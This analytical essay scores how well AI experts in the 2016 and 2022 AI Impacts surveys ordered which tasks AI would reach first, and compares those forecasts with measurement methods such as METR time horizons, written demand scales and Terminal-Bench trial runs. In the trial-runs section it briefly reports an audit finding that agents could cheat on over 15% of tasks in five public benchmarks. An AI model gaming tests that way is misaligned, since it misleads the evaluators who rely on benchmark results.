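Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts with the help of other judges and was impressed by the dates. He counted six tasks that AI achieved earlier than the median forecast and six that came later, including overdue ones it hadn't yet achieved. His table seems to contain at least seven late ones, but either count suggests little overall bias. The experts had given at least a 90% chance to only one event that didn't happen, a machine beating the best Angry Birds players. They had also expected AI to write good high-school history essays in 2023, the year in which he judged that it could.

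He then graded the 2022 survey, which asked about the same tasks in the same words. Nine tasks had been reached by June 2023, and the experts had put all nine too late. In eight cases the task arrived before the date to which they had given a 10% chance. Three of the nine had been reached before the survey even began, but the median respondent put them years in the future:

| Task already reached | Year reached | Expected in the 2022 survey |
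|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 |
| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | 2025 |
| Write simple sorting code in Python | 2021 | 2025 |

Respondents could answer "zero years", and a few did. In the later 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues again kept every old task, whether or not they thought AI had already done it. Their fitted curves start at the survey date, so even a task that AI had already done gets a pooled date in the future.

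Alexander also judged that the 2022 order was poor, reporting a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks that experts expected soonest and the ones that AI reached. It is fair to call the experts of 2016 good forecasters and those of 2022 bad ones based on their scores for the dates, but not based on their scores for the order.

### The concordance of the two surveys

Alexander didn't calculate a concordance, but his tables contain the data needed for one. The following figures are new calculations from his dates and marks, and anyone relying on them should recheck them.

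The calculation compares each of the nine tasks that he marks as reached in both tables with the 23 others. For each reached task, it counts how many of the 23 the experts put later (right), at the same date (tied) or earlier (wrong).

| Task reached | 2016 date | Right, tied, wrong | 2022 date | Right, tied, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 23, 0, 0 | 2027 | 8, 13, 2 |
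| Group unfamiliar objects | 2020.5 | 21, 0, 2 | 2025 | 21, 1, 1 |
| Learn to sort long lists | 2021 | 20, 1, 2 | 2027 | 8, 13, 2 |
| Answer factual questions | 2021 | 20, 1, 2 | 2026.5 | 21, 0, 2 |
| Write a history essay | 2023 | 17, 1, 5 | 2025 | 21, 1, 1 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 4, 11, 8 | 2025 | 21, 1, 1 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 4, 11, 8 | 2027 | 8, 13, 2 |
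| Answer questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 4, 11, 8 | 2032 | 1, 5, 17 |
| Explain moves in a game | 2026 | 4, 11, 8 | 2031 | 6, 0, 17 |
| Total of 207 pairs | | 117, 47, 43 | | 115, 47, 45 |

The concordance is 140.5/207, or 0.68, for 2016 and 138.5/207, or 0.67, for 2022. In other words, the two surveys differ by two pairs out of 207. (Alexander's 2016 table also has StarCraft in 2020, although the median wait of five years implies 2021. Correcting that raises the 2016 figure to 0.69.)

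This comparison includes three tasks that AI had already done by 2022, so placing them that year was not a forecast. Without them, six reached tasks and 138 pairs remain, and the concordance falls to 0.63 for 2016 and 0.59 for 2022. The 2022 figure fits Alexander's low correlation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect order, it becomes 2 × 0.587 − 1, or 0.17.

For these six tasks, the accuracy of the order changed only a little between the surveys, but the accuracy of the dates changed a lot. The 2016 forecasts missed by 2.3 years on average and the 2022 forecasts by 5.9, although the 2022 respondents had seen far more of the technology. (These averages leave out tasks that AI hadn't achieved, such as Angry Birds, for which the 2016 date had already passed.) The accuracy of a survey's dates is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of its order, and inaccurate dates are no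 reason to discard the order.

Neither survey produced a good order, though. A concordance of 0.68 means that the experts correctly ordered about two in three pairs of a reached and an unreached task, counting ties as half correct. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, undergraduates' pooled rankings of lists such as presidents and cities averaged 0.84.

### How little data there is

The 207 pairs come from nine reached tasks, each of which appears in 23 pairs. If AI had reached nine of the 32 tasks at random, the 2016 order would have scored 0.68 or better about 5% of the time, and the 2022 order 0.67 or better about 6% of the time. With only the six later tasks, the 2016 order would match or beat its actual score by chance about one time in seven, and the 2022 order about one time in four.

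Even these figures overstate the evidence, because they were calculated as if the tasks were independent. According to Alexander's judges, ChatGPT alone achieved five of the nine when it appeared in late 2022, so a single guess about how well language models would do would have made an expert more or less accurate on all five.

The errors are also concentrated in a few tasks. Four tasks about games that AI hadn't mastered (Angry Birds, StarCraft, Go with limited practice, and Atari after twenty minutes) account for 25 of the 43 wrong pairs in 2016, and folding laundry accounts for five more. This agrees with Levermore's impression that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and coding and more slowly in games and robotics.

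In 2022, most of the errors came instead from tasks judged achievable earlier than the experts expected. Explaining moves and answering questions with no settled answer account for 34 of the 45 wrong pairs, because the experts expected them in 2031 and 2032 but the judges decided that ChatGPT could already do them. Both tasks are loosely described, so the experts may have been wrong about AI or may only have had a higher standard in mind than the judges.

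### When graders disagree

The two graders' final marks, in Levermore's revised list and Alexander's 2016 table, agree on 31 of the 32 tasks and differ only on the history essay. But the graders had compared notes, so their marks weren't independent, and their discussions turned up disagreements on several other tasks.

They disagreed about StarCraft because DeepMind's program AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of human players but not the champions. It had therefore beaten "the best human players" if the phrase means strong professionals, but not if it means the best player in the world. A limit on clicking speed also held AlphaStar back, and the survey's description includes no such limit. A lab might have been able to win by removing the limit, which would make the task feasible though not achieved.

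For the essay, the graders had to decide what counts as a high mark. Levermore had found a teacher who gave two of ChatGPT's history essays 9 out of 20 or less. Levermore later accepted that Microsoft's Bing chatbot was good enough, but it had come out too late for his February deadline. Counting the essay as achieved would have raised the Brier score to 0.24, which is worse than the score from giving every task the same chance.

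One grader at first judged machine transcription against the best professionals, although the task description requires only the level of a typical person. Graders can misread a task description just as respondents can. Alexander's 2016 table counts transcribing speech and building a new view of a scene from a video as reached, but the 2022 table counts neither.

A researcher at AI Impacts initially objected to counting either sorting task, because he thought the descriptions ruled out the kind of system that had done them. Levermore read the Python description as limiting only what the system receives when it starts work.

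The next table shows how much the concordance depends on such decisions. All rows use Alexander's dates.

| Tasks counted as reached | 2016 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| The nine in both of his tables | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Only the six first reached after the 2022 survey, leaving out the other three | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| The nine, plus video reconstruction and transcription | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| The nine, minus the two sorting tasks | 0.68 | 0.61 |
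| The nine, minus explaining moves and questions with no settled answer | 0.76 | 0.82 |

In the last two rows, the tasks taken off the list count as unreached.

A strict grader who thinks ChatGPT failed the two loosest tasks would conclude that the 2022 experts ordered the tasks fairly well, and better than the experts in the earlier survey. A grader who accepts the judges' marks and looks only at new achievements would call the 2022 order barely better than chance. Both positions are defensible, but choosing between them changes the 2022 score by more than 0.2, while the two surveys' scores differ by at most 0.07 in any row.

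Ideally, several graders would mark each task independently and report how often they agreed. If they disagreed on a task, the analyst could count it as half reached, or calculate the score once with the task reached and once with it not reached. Graders would also be less tempted to judge the experts too generously or too harshly if they decided how to read each description before seeing the forecasts.

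### The novel and the theorems

The experts also expected AI to write a novel that makes the *New York Times* bestseller list before it proves theorems fit for top mathematics journals, two of the hardest tasks on the list. This order held in all three surveys with known task dates. The median dates were 2046 for the novel and 2066 for the theorems in the 2016 survey, and 2032 and 2037 in the 2022 survey. In the 2023 survey, the pooled dates were apparently about two decades apart, as in 2016. Grace and colleagues' chart shows the novel on an axis for the next decade or so and the theorems on a separate axis for distant milestones, along with AI surgeons and the Millennium Prize.

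Events since then have favoured the theorems. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with a collection of 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) already cites the collection.

Whether this completes the task depends on what a grader requires. A Lean proof shows that a theorem follows from its stated assumptions, but journals also require results to be new and interesting, and no journal could have reviewed the collection in so short a time. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors. Levermore's short description of the task, "Prove and generate top theorems", also requires the machine to come up with the theorems, so solving problems that people had already posed wouldn't be enough.

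However, the survey question is only whether a leading lab could do the task within a year. If even a modest share of the manuscripts are correct and of journal quality, and the model chose some of the theorems itself, it would be hard to deny that the task is feasible. A grader today could reasonably mark it as probably reached, and revise the mark once mathematicians have read the papers.

The novel is harder to judge because the bestseller list doesn't show whether a person or a machine wrote a book. Authors who rely heavily on AI have reasons to keep quiet about it, and a machine-written book could sell because of a famous name on the cover. If no machine-written novel has made the list, that might be because machines can't write one, because no well-resourced lab has tried, or because publishers and readers don't want one. Only the first would mean the task wasn't feasible.

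The experts probably put the pair in the wrong order, judging by what AI has publicly achieved. But we still don't know which task became feasible first, because the novel might have become feasible before the other task without anyone noticing.

The size of the error also depends on the probability level. According to Levermore's table, the median respondent in 2016 gave the novel and the theorems each a 10% chance of being feasible by 2026, so someone using the survey to prepare for early surprises would have had no reason to expect the novel first. The twenty-year gap between the two tasks appears only at the 50% level.

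### What the theorems do to the score

The theorems were last on the list in both 2016 and 2022, so if AI has reached them, every task it hasn't reached forms a wrong pair with them. Adding the theorems to Alexander's nine tasks without changing his other marks lowers the concordance from 0.68 to 0.60 for the 2016 survey and from 0.67 to 0.59 for the 2022 survey.

The Putnam competition should probably be counted the same way as the theorems. A model that can produce new research mathematics should be able to match the best undergraduates on contest problems, although the manuscripts don't test that. If both tasks count as reached, the 2016 order falls to 0.53, barely above chance. The 2022 order stays at 0.59 because those respondents had moved the forecast for the Putnam competition from 2051 to 2027.

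The 2016 respondents also put the two mathematical tasks in a doubtful order at the 10% level. They gave the theorems a 10% chance within ten years, but the Putnam competition a 10% chance only within fifteen. At the 50% level they put the Putnam competition fifteen years before the theorems, which is the more natural order, since contest problems, unlike research problems, have known solutions.

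These scores show how much one or two tasks matter, but they aren't proper scores for late 2026, because they combine a judgement from October 2026 with marks from June 2023. AI has very likely reached other tasks since then. Each of those tasks would turn one of the theorems' wrong pairs into a pair of reached tasks, whose order would depend on which one AI reached first. Counting tasks such as translation and telephone banking as reached would probably improve the score, because the experts had expected them early.

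### Tasks whose marks are out of date

Alexander marked all six tasks in the next table as unreached in June 2023. Most of those marks are now too old to rely on. The last column gives the kind of evidence a grader would need.

| Task | 2016 date | 2022 date | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Matches against the best players on new levels |
| Fold laundry | 2021.5 | 2027 | A timed comparison with clothing-store employees |
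| Top 40 song | 2026 | 2029 | A blind comparison with current hits, since "good enough" has no agreed test |
| Bestselling novel | 2046 | 2032 | A place on the list and proof that a machine wrote the book |
| Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | Expert marking of answers to unseen problems |
| Publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | Journal decisions on the machine's papers |

The dates that both surveys predicted for Angry Birds have passed. In 2022 the experts still expected AI to achieve it before any other task on the list, but AI had not done so when Alexander wrote. If it still hasn't, each pair of Angry Birds and a task AI has achieved will count as an error in the experts' order.

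Someone checking the order could easily mark laundry folding as achieved too soon, because a video of a robot folding shirts doesn't show how many attempts failed or how the robot compares with a shop employee.

Some graders might judge the Top 40 song milestone by chart success rather than by a blind comparison, and graders who use different tests could disagree by years about when AI reached it.

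### Newer surveys and older questions

The 2023 survey can't yet be scored in the same way from published marks, but its full set of anonymised responses is available to anyone, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Someone with an up-to-date list of the tasks AI has achieved could score both the pooled order and the order within each person's four answers. The second score would show whether individual experts can tell easy tasks from hard ones, or whether the distinction appears only when their answers are pooled.

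A check would have to leave out tasks that AI had already done by October 2023, and Alexander judged that several had been. The seven tasks added that year would be the most useful, because none has a long history of previous answers. The experts gave some of them, such as building a payment site and fine-tuning a language model, at least an even chance of being done by 2028, so those forecasts can be checked soon.

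For AI Impacts' latest round, from December 2024, Portfolio reports an even chance of automating every occupation by 2098. That is 56 years after the date for high-level machine intelligence, so the gap between the two dates has narrowed. The article gives no dates for individual tasks, so it doesn't show whether the experts had changed their minds about the novel and the theorems. If those dates are available, a grader could check them at once against tasks AI first achieved in 2025 and 2026, because the answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

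Half of the respondents to the 2016 survey gave the probability that each task would be feasible within ten years. Nobody could score these answers in 2023, and Levermore left them out, because none of the dates had arrived. The ten years ended in the summer of 2026, so the answers now allow a cleaner test than Levermore's. A grader only has to decide whether each task was feasible by mid-2026 and doesn't have to round or interpolate the forecasts.

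The stated chances would also separate the fifteen tasks whose median dates are tied at ten years. Those ties are why so many pairs in the 2016 calculation earn only half a point. If the tasks in this group with higher stated chances were feasible by 2026 more often than the others, the experts knew more about the order than their dates show.

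## Why experts put tasks in the wrong order, and when measurement does better

The experts' mistakes cluster on a few tasks. By Alexander's scoring, most of the pairs that experts put in the wrong order in the 2016 survey involve folding laundry or one of four game tasks. Several causes could produce such clusters, and each would produce a different pattern in the data.

### Easy for people but hard for machines

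Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy, such as picking up a sock, and do well at what people find hard, such as algebra. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) discusses an evolutionary explanation. Humans have been perceiving and moving for so long that nearly everyone does both well and hardly notices the effort. Mathematics and coding are recent, and people's ability at them varies widely, so they seem hard. Someone who ordered tasks from easiest to hardest for AI by how hard they feel to people would put physical work too early and mathematics too late.

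The 2016 order contains mistakes of this kind. Respondents put Angry Birds and laundry near the start, and these two tasks account for 13 of the 43 wrong pairs. They put publishable theorems last, although AI can probably prove them by now.

But StarCraft and Go with limited practice account for another 12 wrongly ordered pairs, and both are very hard for people at the level set in the survey. Respondents may have placed them early because AlphaGo had recently beaten a top player, which would be a mistake about AI rather than about human effort.

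The paradox is also unreliable for ordering tasks. People group unfamiliar objects and follow speech with little effort, yet Alexander's 2016 table lists AI as achieving the first in 2021 and the second in 2022. Schaal adds three other factors: the amount of digital training data, the amount of tacit knowledge the task requires, and how much better the brain's structure suits the task than an artificial neural network's. Plentiful recordings could explain why speech was an exception. But four factors can explain almost any result afterwards, so they help with forecasting only if someone rates the tasks on them in advance.

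A separate group could rate how hard each task is for people, to test whether this misled the experts. If the experts' order matches those ratings more closely than the actual order of difficulty for AI does, the experts probably relied too much on how hard the tasks are for people. Otherwise, this explanation is wrong, or at least explains little of their error.

### Tasks that become feasible together

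A new method can make many tasks feasible sooner all at once. Suppose experts expect AI to do three writing tasks in 6, 8 and 10 years and three robot tasks in 5, 7 and 9. A new kind of language model then shortens the times for the writing tasks by 60%, to 2.4, 3.2 and 4 years, but doesn't change those for the robot tasks. The experts ordered the tasks correctly within each group, but they got the order wrong for six of the nine pairs that combine a writing task with a robot task.

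This is roughly what happened in 2022 with the five tasks that Alexander's judges credited to ChatGPT. The next table compares these five with the other four reached tasks and gives each group's concordance with the 23 tasks still unreached in June 2023. The figures are new calculations from his tables.

| Reached tasks | 2016 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| The five that ChatGPT reached | 0.60 | 0.52 |
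| The other four | 0.77 | 0.86 |

In both surveys, the experts did worse on ChatGPT's tasks, as we would expect if a jump had changed the order. But much of the difference comes from two loosely described tasks, explaining a game-playing machine's moves and answering questions with no settled answer. Without them, the figures in the first row rise to 0.73 and 0.72. The experts' apparent failure to foresee the jump may therefore partly reflect disagreement about what those two tasks required. The 2022 figure for the other four tasks also overstates the experts' foresight, because AI had done three of them before the survey.

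A jump would be less likely if experts misplaced tasks just as badly when unrelated methods solved them, or if they ordered similar tasks within a group as badly as they ordered the groups. Five abilities that arrived at the same time can't show the order within a group. But they may not actually have arrived together, because ChatGPT was easy for anyone to test, and graders could have used its release date for some abilities that earlier models already had.

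Studies of automation also suggest that language models changed the order. Schaal had a language model rate about 19,000 work tasks on the four factors and combined the ratings into occupation scores. These correlated at 0.72 with an earlier index of what language models can help with, but did not correlate positively with indices made before such models. This shows that ideas about which work AI will reach first changed a great deal within a few years, though comparing ratings with other ratings doesn't show which index is right.

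Experts may fail to foresee a jump in AI capability because they judge difficulty by the tools they have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, suggests in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that one computer science graduate could by then do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier. He based the five-year figure on informal Twitter replies and his own impression. Better tools change the order of difficulty when they speed up some tasks more than others, and a researcher struggling with today's tools has little way of knowing which of her problems the next ones will make easy.

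Yudkowsky also points out that the first impressive tasks AI manages will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. A list of recent achievements is therefore a biased sample, which will make experts look too pessimistic even if they are too optimistic just as often across all tasks. The nine tasks in the 2022 survey that AI has reached all came earlier than expected, partly because tasks that will come later than expected can't be on such a list yet.

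### Tasks that few people work on

Money and effort can change the order in which AI achieves tasks even if the experts are right about the technology. The surveys' definition of "feasible" was meant to exclude this effect, but graders mostly see what someone has tried, so a popular task will tend to be recorded as achieved before a neglected one.

If neglect is the cause, tasks with few serious attempts should be overdue more often than popular tasks with similar forecasts. Checking this requires a record of who tried each task and how much effort and money they put in. A large, well-funded attempt would be even better evidence. If a major lab took on Angry Birds and won within a few months, the experts' early date would look much more reasonable. If the lab failed after several years of work, the experts were probably wrong about the technology.

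Respondents may also find it hard to follow the instruction. Someone who has never heard of anyone working on a task may think it is far off. To measure this, a survey could tell a random half of respondents that a leading lab has just started a large project on the task. This news should not change their estimate of the chance that a lab could do the task within a year if it chose to. If that half gives earlier dates than the other half, respondents' answers partly reflect how much effort they think labs are putting into the task.

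### Tasks outside the expert's field

Specialists seem to be more optimistic about their own subjects. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of forecasting methods for health technology, cites an analysis of a German survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998. Both were Delphi studies, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. Experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable about a technology tended to be more optimistic than those who rated themselves somewhat less knowledgeable.

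This could distort a pooled order even if specialists in every field behave alike. Suppose respondents expect AI to do any task in their own field within 6 years and any other task within 10. If 60% of them work on language and 5% on robots, the median forecast is 6 years for a language task and 10 for a robot task. Language tasks would then rank as easier only because most respondents work on language.

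If a survey records respondents' fields, an analyst can check whether limited knowledge of other fields caused the mistakes by comparing how specialists and outsiders order the same tasks. If both groups produce the same order, limited knowledge wasn't the cause. If the orders differ, the results will eventually show which was better. The specialists could be wrong too, since people who choose a field tend to believe in it.

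Even within a field, most researchers don't work closely with the leading project. Yudkowsky argues that the timing of a breakthrough depends on the people who know most, while a typical researcher judges from average knowledge. His example is Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction and three years later oversaw the first one. A survey of published authors mainly collects average knowledge, and pooling the answers doesn't add knowledge that only a few people in one laboratory have.

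### The least impressive impossible feat

Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) was very far off. Two stayed quiet. From the audience, he asked the panel to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI would not manage within two years.

After a silence, two panellists answered, more tentatively than before. One suggested a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other suggested Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was 50% to 60%, and this panellist was quite confident that no technique would reach 80% or 90% within two years. Within months, a new paper reported up to 70%. When Yudkowsky told the story, one year of the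 forecast period remained.

The question is a good test because it's hard to answer safely. Anyone can name something far beyond AI, such as curing every disease. The least impressive feat still out of reach lies just past the boundary, so an expert needs a sense of both the order of tasks and the pace of progress to find it. Both panellists named things that people do without much thought, so they seem to have known Moravec's paradox well, but one of them still didn't foresee how soon programs would improve at pronouns.

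Yudkowsky takes the silence as a sign that most of the panel had no worked-out model behind their confidence about the distant future. He gives them credit for realising, once asked, how hard it is to forecast even two years ahead. But people also go quiet when they fear looking foolish in public, or when nobody has asked them the question before. Yudkowsky himself mentions another reason, which is that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was present and could have set his company to work on anything that sounded too easy.

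We can't distinguish between these explanations from a single panel, and we don't know how many other panels would have answered readily. The story also doesn't show that experts are bad at ordering tasks. Thinking up a task is harder than sorting a list of ten, and the same people might have sorted such a list without trouble.

A reader of the essay suggested asking surveyed researchers what they are confident AI won't achieve in the next few years. That would turn the anecdote into a proper test. Suppose 200 researchers each privately described one feat and gave it a 95% chance of remaining undone for two years. If their confidence was justified, AI should achieve about ten of the feats in that time. Forty would suggest serious overconfidence, while none might mean that the researchers had named feats far beyond what AI could almost do. The analyst would have to group similar answers, because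 one new method could lead to dozens of the feats being achieved together.

### Timing skilled people

Tasks can also be ordered without asking anyone for a forecast. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) ranked about 170 tasks by how long skilled people need for them, from about a second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster.

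METR timed experienced programmers and other specialists on more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that limits the influence of very slow attempts. Sixteen models released between 2019 and 2025 then tried each task about eight times. In a straight-line fit, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation between tasks in the models' average success rate.

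That is a strong relationship, but the longest task takes about 100,000 times as long as the shortest, and almost any sensible measure would rank a week of programming as harder than a multiple-choice question. Kwa and colleagues note that tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for models, so time is a much poorer guide to difficulty among tasks of similar length.

Their formula for a model's chance of success on a task shows how gradual the change is:

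p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than h. If it is five times shorter and h is one hour, the formula gives an 80% chance of success at 12 minutes, 36% at two hours and 20% at five hours. The model will therefore often fail at a one-hour task and succeed at a two-hour one.

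Human completion time also depends on who is timed. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. A ranking that used experts' times for some tasks and newcomers' times for others could easily put the tasks in the wrong order.

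Measured times are scarcest for the longest tasks. In the original study, 21 of 169 tasks had only researchers' estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that experts' estimates, or times from quality checks, replace the missing measurements, so the ranking of the longest tasks depends largely on judgement. Still, a programmer can much more easily estimate how long a task would take her than when AI will do it, because she regularly learns how long her work took.

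METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) considers what would happen if a task's difficulty for models could differ from the time it takes humans. It tentatively concludes that this is unlikely to move the results outside their existing error ranges. But each result is an average over many tasks for one model, and errors about individual tasks can cancel out in an average and still leave the tasks in the wrong order.

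Human time measures how difficult a task is for people, so its success here is an exception to Moravec's paradox. Within software, tasks that take people longer are usually harder for models too, but this does not hold across different kinds of work. For example, a shop worker can fold a shirt in less than a minute, so human time would wrongly place shirt folding among the easiest tasks in METR's suite.

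Timing people is also slow and expensive. *BRIDGE (2026)* proposes instead estimating difficulty from which tasks models pass and fail, then converting those estimates into human time. New tasks would not each need a human study, but models would have to attempt them first.

### Rating tasks on written scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) breaks difficulty into 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other people's minds. Each demand has a written scale from 0 to 5 or more, with examples for every level. A puzzle about what someone falsely believes might score 4 for understanding minds and 0 for reasoning with quantities.

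The language model GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Five people also rated a sample and then agreed on joint ratings through a Delphi process. The correlation between their joint ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 over the 18 scales. The OECD's experts, who had to say whether AI could answer a question, agreed far less. Raters seem to agree more easily on what a question demands than on whether AI can meet those demands, though the two studies used different questions and measures of agreement.

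Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions and trained a separate program for each model to predict its successes from the ratings. They scored the predictions by how often a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Like concordance, this measure is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect order. The average was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of the training and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. A language model trained directly on the wording of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but scored only 0.79 on tasks left out of the training.

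These figures are much higher than the 0.68 for the 2016 survey, but the prediction was much easier. The programs had data on how the same model did on thousands of other questions, while the experts had to place tasks years before any system could do them. Ordering future achievements would also require forecasting which abilities will improve first. In the study, larger models mostly had more knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step gained in logic, mathematics and understanding minds. If one task demands a lot of knowledge and another a lot of logic, their order depends on which ability improves first.

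The published scales cover only text. Few of the questions were at the highest levels, so the ratings covered the fewest examples of the tasks that the best models find hard.

### Trying the tasks on current models

The most direct way to check an expert's ordering is to run current models on the tasks. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) draws on more than a year of writing and reviewing tasks for Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on programming and system administration. The benchmark's guidelines start from what is hard for a human expert, but Bercovich says trial runs often show that a task its author thought was hard is easy for models, or the reverse.

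For example, a person would need days to read a million lines of computer logs, which a model can do in seconds. But interactive terminal programs can stop an agent completely. GPT-5 once opened a simple text editor and couldn't work out how to use it. Someone ranking these two tasks by human effort would wrongly rate reading the logs as harder. Bercovich doesn't report how often task authors are wrong, so the evidence is one experienced reviewer's impression.

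Trial runs have their own errors. Bercovich recommends batches of five, but a model that succeeds at a task 30% of the time will fail all five attempts about 17% of the time. A model can also fail for a trivial reason, such as putting a dollar sign where the test expects a plain number, or pass without doing the work. An audit he cites found that agents could cheat on more than 15% of the tasks in five public benchmarks. Someone has to read the records of the attempts and judge which of these happened.

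The larger limitation is that all tasks with no successes are tied. Trials can show that models fail both to prove a famous conjecture and to run a company for a year, but not which they will manage first. Partial credit, which Bercovich wants more of, breaks some of these ties by showing how far each attempt got.

### Where judgement is still needed

The next table considers how well each kind of measurement would work for four tasks from the AI Impacts list.

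| Task | Timing people | Written demand scales | Trial runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a payment-processing website | Works well | Cover most of it | Possible, with automatic tests |
| Fold laundry | Makes it look far too easy | Don't cover physical work | Need a robot and a shop-quality standard |
| Explain a game-playing machine's moves | Hard, since no one agrees when an explanation is good enough | Cover it, but not the missing standard | Need a panel of laymen |
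| Write a bestselling novel | Unhelpful, since authors differ so much | Cover the writing but not the sales | Need a publisher and months of waiting |

Measurement works best for the website task, which is probably also the easiest for experts to judge. Measuring the other tasks would require a standard or equipment that doesn't exist yet. Experts can still give opinions about those tasks, which is the main advantage of asking them, but without a standard their answers are hard to interpret. A better description of the move-explanation task would help both methods.

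Measurement also depends on judgement because somebody has to write the test. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that a test question is most informative when its difficulty is close to what the best models can do. As models improve, such questions have to come from a small number of highly skilled people who can guess what will stay hard. This part of their argument is a theoretical model, and their evidence that such people are scarce comes from a platform for hiring them. But Bercovich's experience with tasks that turn out too easy suggests the problem is real.

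Older evidence on technology forecasts supports using both expert judgement and measurement. Fye (2013) found that quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, but that experts predicted the largest number of events that later happened. Shorter-term forecasts were also more accurate than longer-term ones.

Energy researchers have combined expert judgement with measurement. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that experts are poor at estimating the future cost of new technologies but can reliably judge how complex a design is and how much it must be customised for each site. One team collected expert ratings of both and used records of older technologies to turn the ratings into cost forecasts. In a later check against solar and wind power, the forecast ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83% to 100%.

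The same could be tried for AI tasks. Experts would rate how much training data exists for a task, how quickly people can tell whether an attempt worked, and how much dexterity the task requires. The analyst would then check which of these ratings correlate with early arrival among the tasks AI has already reached. There are few such tasks, and the next method could change which ratings matter, as language models seem to have done. But the experts would be answering questions closer to what they know.

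### Briefing the experts

*A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) draws on reviews showing that experts' forecasts are often overconfident, meaning that the true value too often falls outside the range they gave. It proposes combining, over repeated rounds, the judgements of technical specialists with those of people who understand public policy and how technologies spread. In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on policy, economic and social factors that might shape a technology gave wider ranges than forecasters who had no help.

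Wider ranges are an improvement if the old ones were too narrow, but the pilot didn't show that the forecasts were more accurate. In an ordering, wider ranges would mainly turn confident claims into near-ties. In the example of two tasks with medians of 5 and 8 years and correlated errors, the earlier task had an 80% chance of coming first. If a briefing persuades the experts to widen the log standard deviation from 0.8 to 1.2, that chance falls to 71%, below the 75% threshold for stating an order. The briefing would not help if the medians were in the wrong order.

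The briefing should also cover what the question asks about. Policy and economics affect when someone publicly achieves a task and when businesses adopt it, but they matter much less to when it becomes feasible. In the AI Impacts survey, a language researcher who has to judge laundry folding would find a page on what current robots can and can't do more useful than one on policy or economics. The survey team could give the page to a random half of respondents and later check which half ordered the tasks more accurately.
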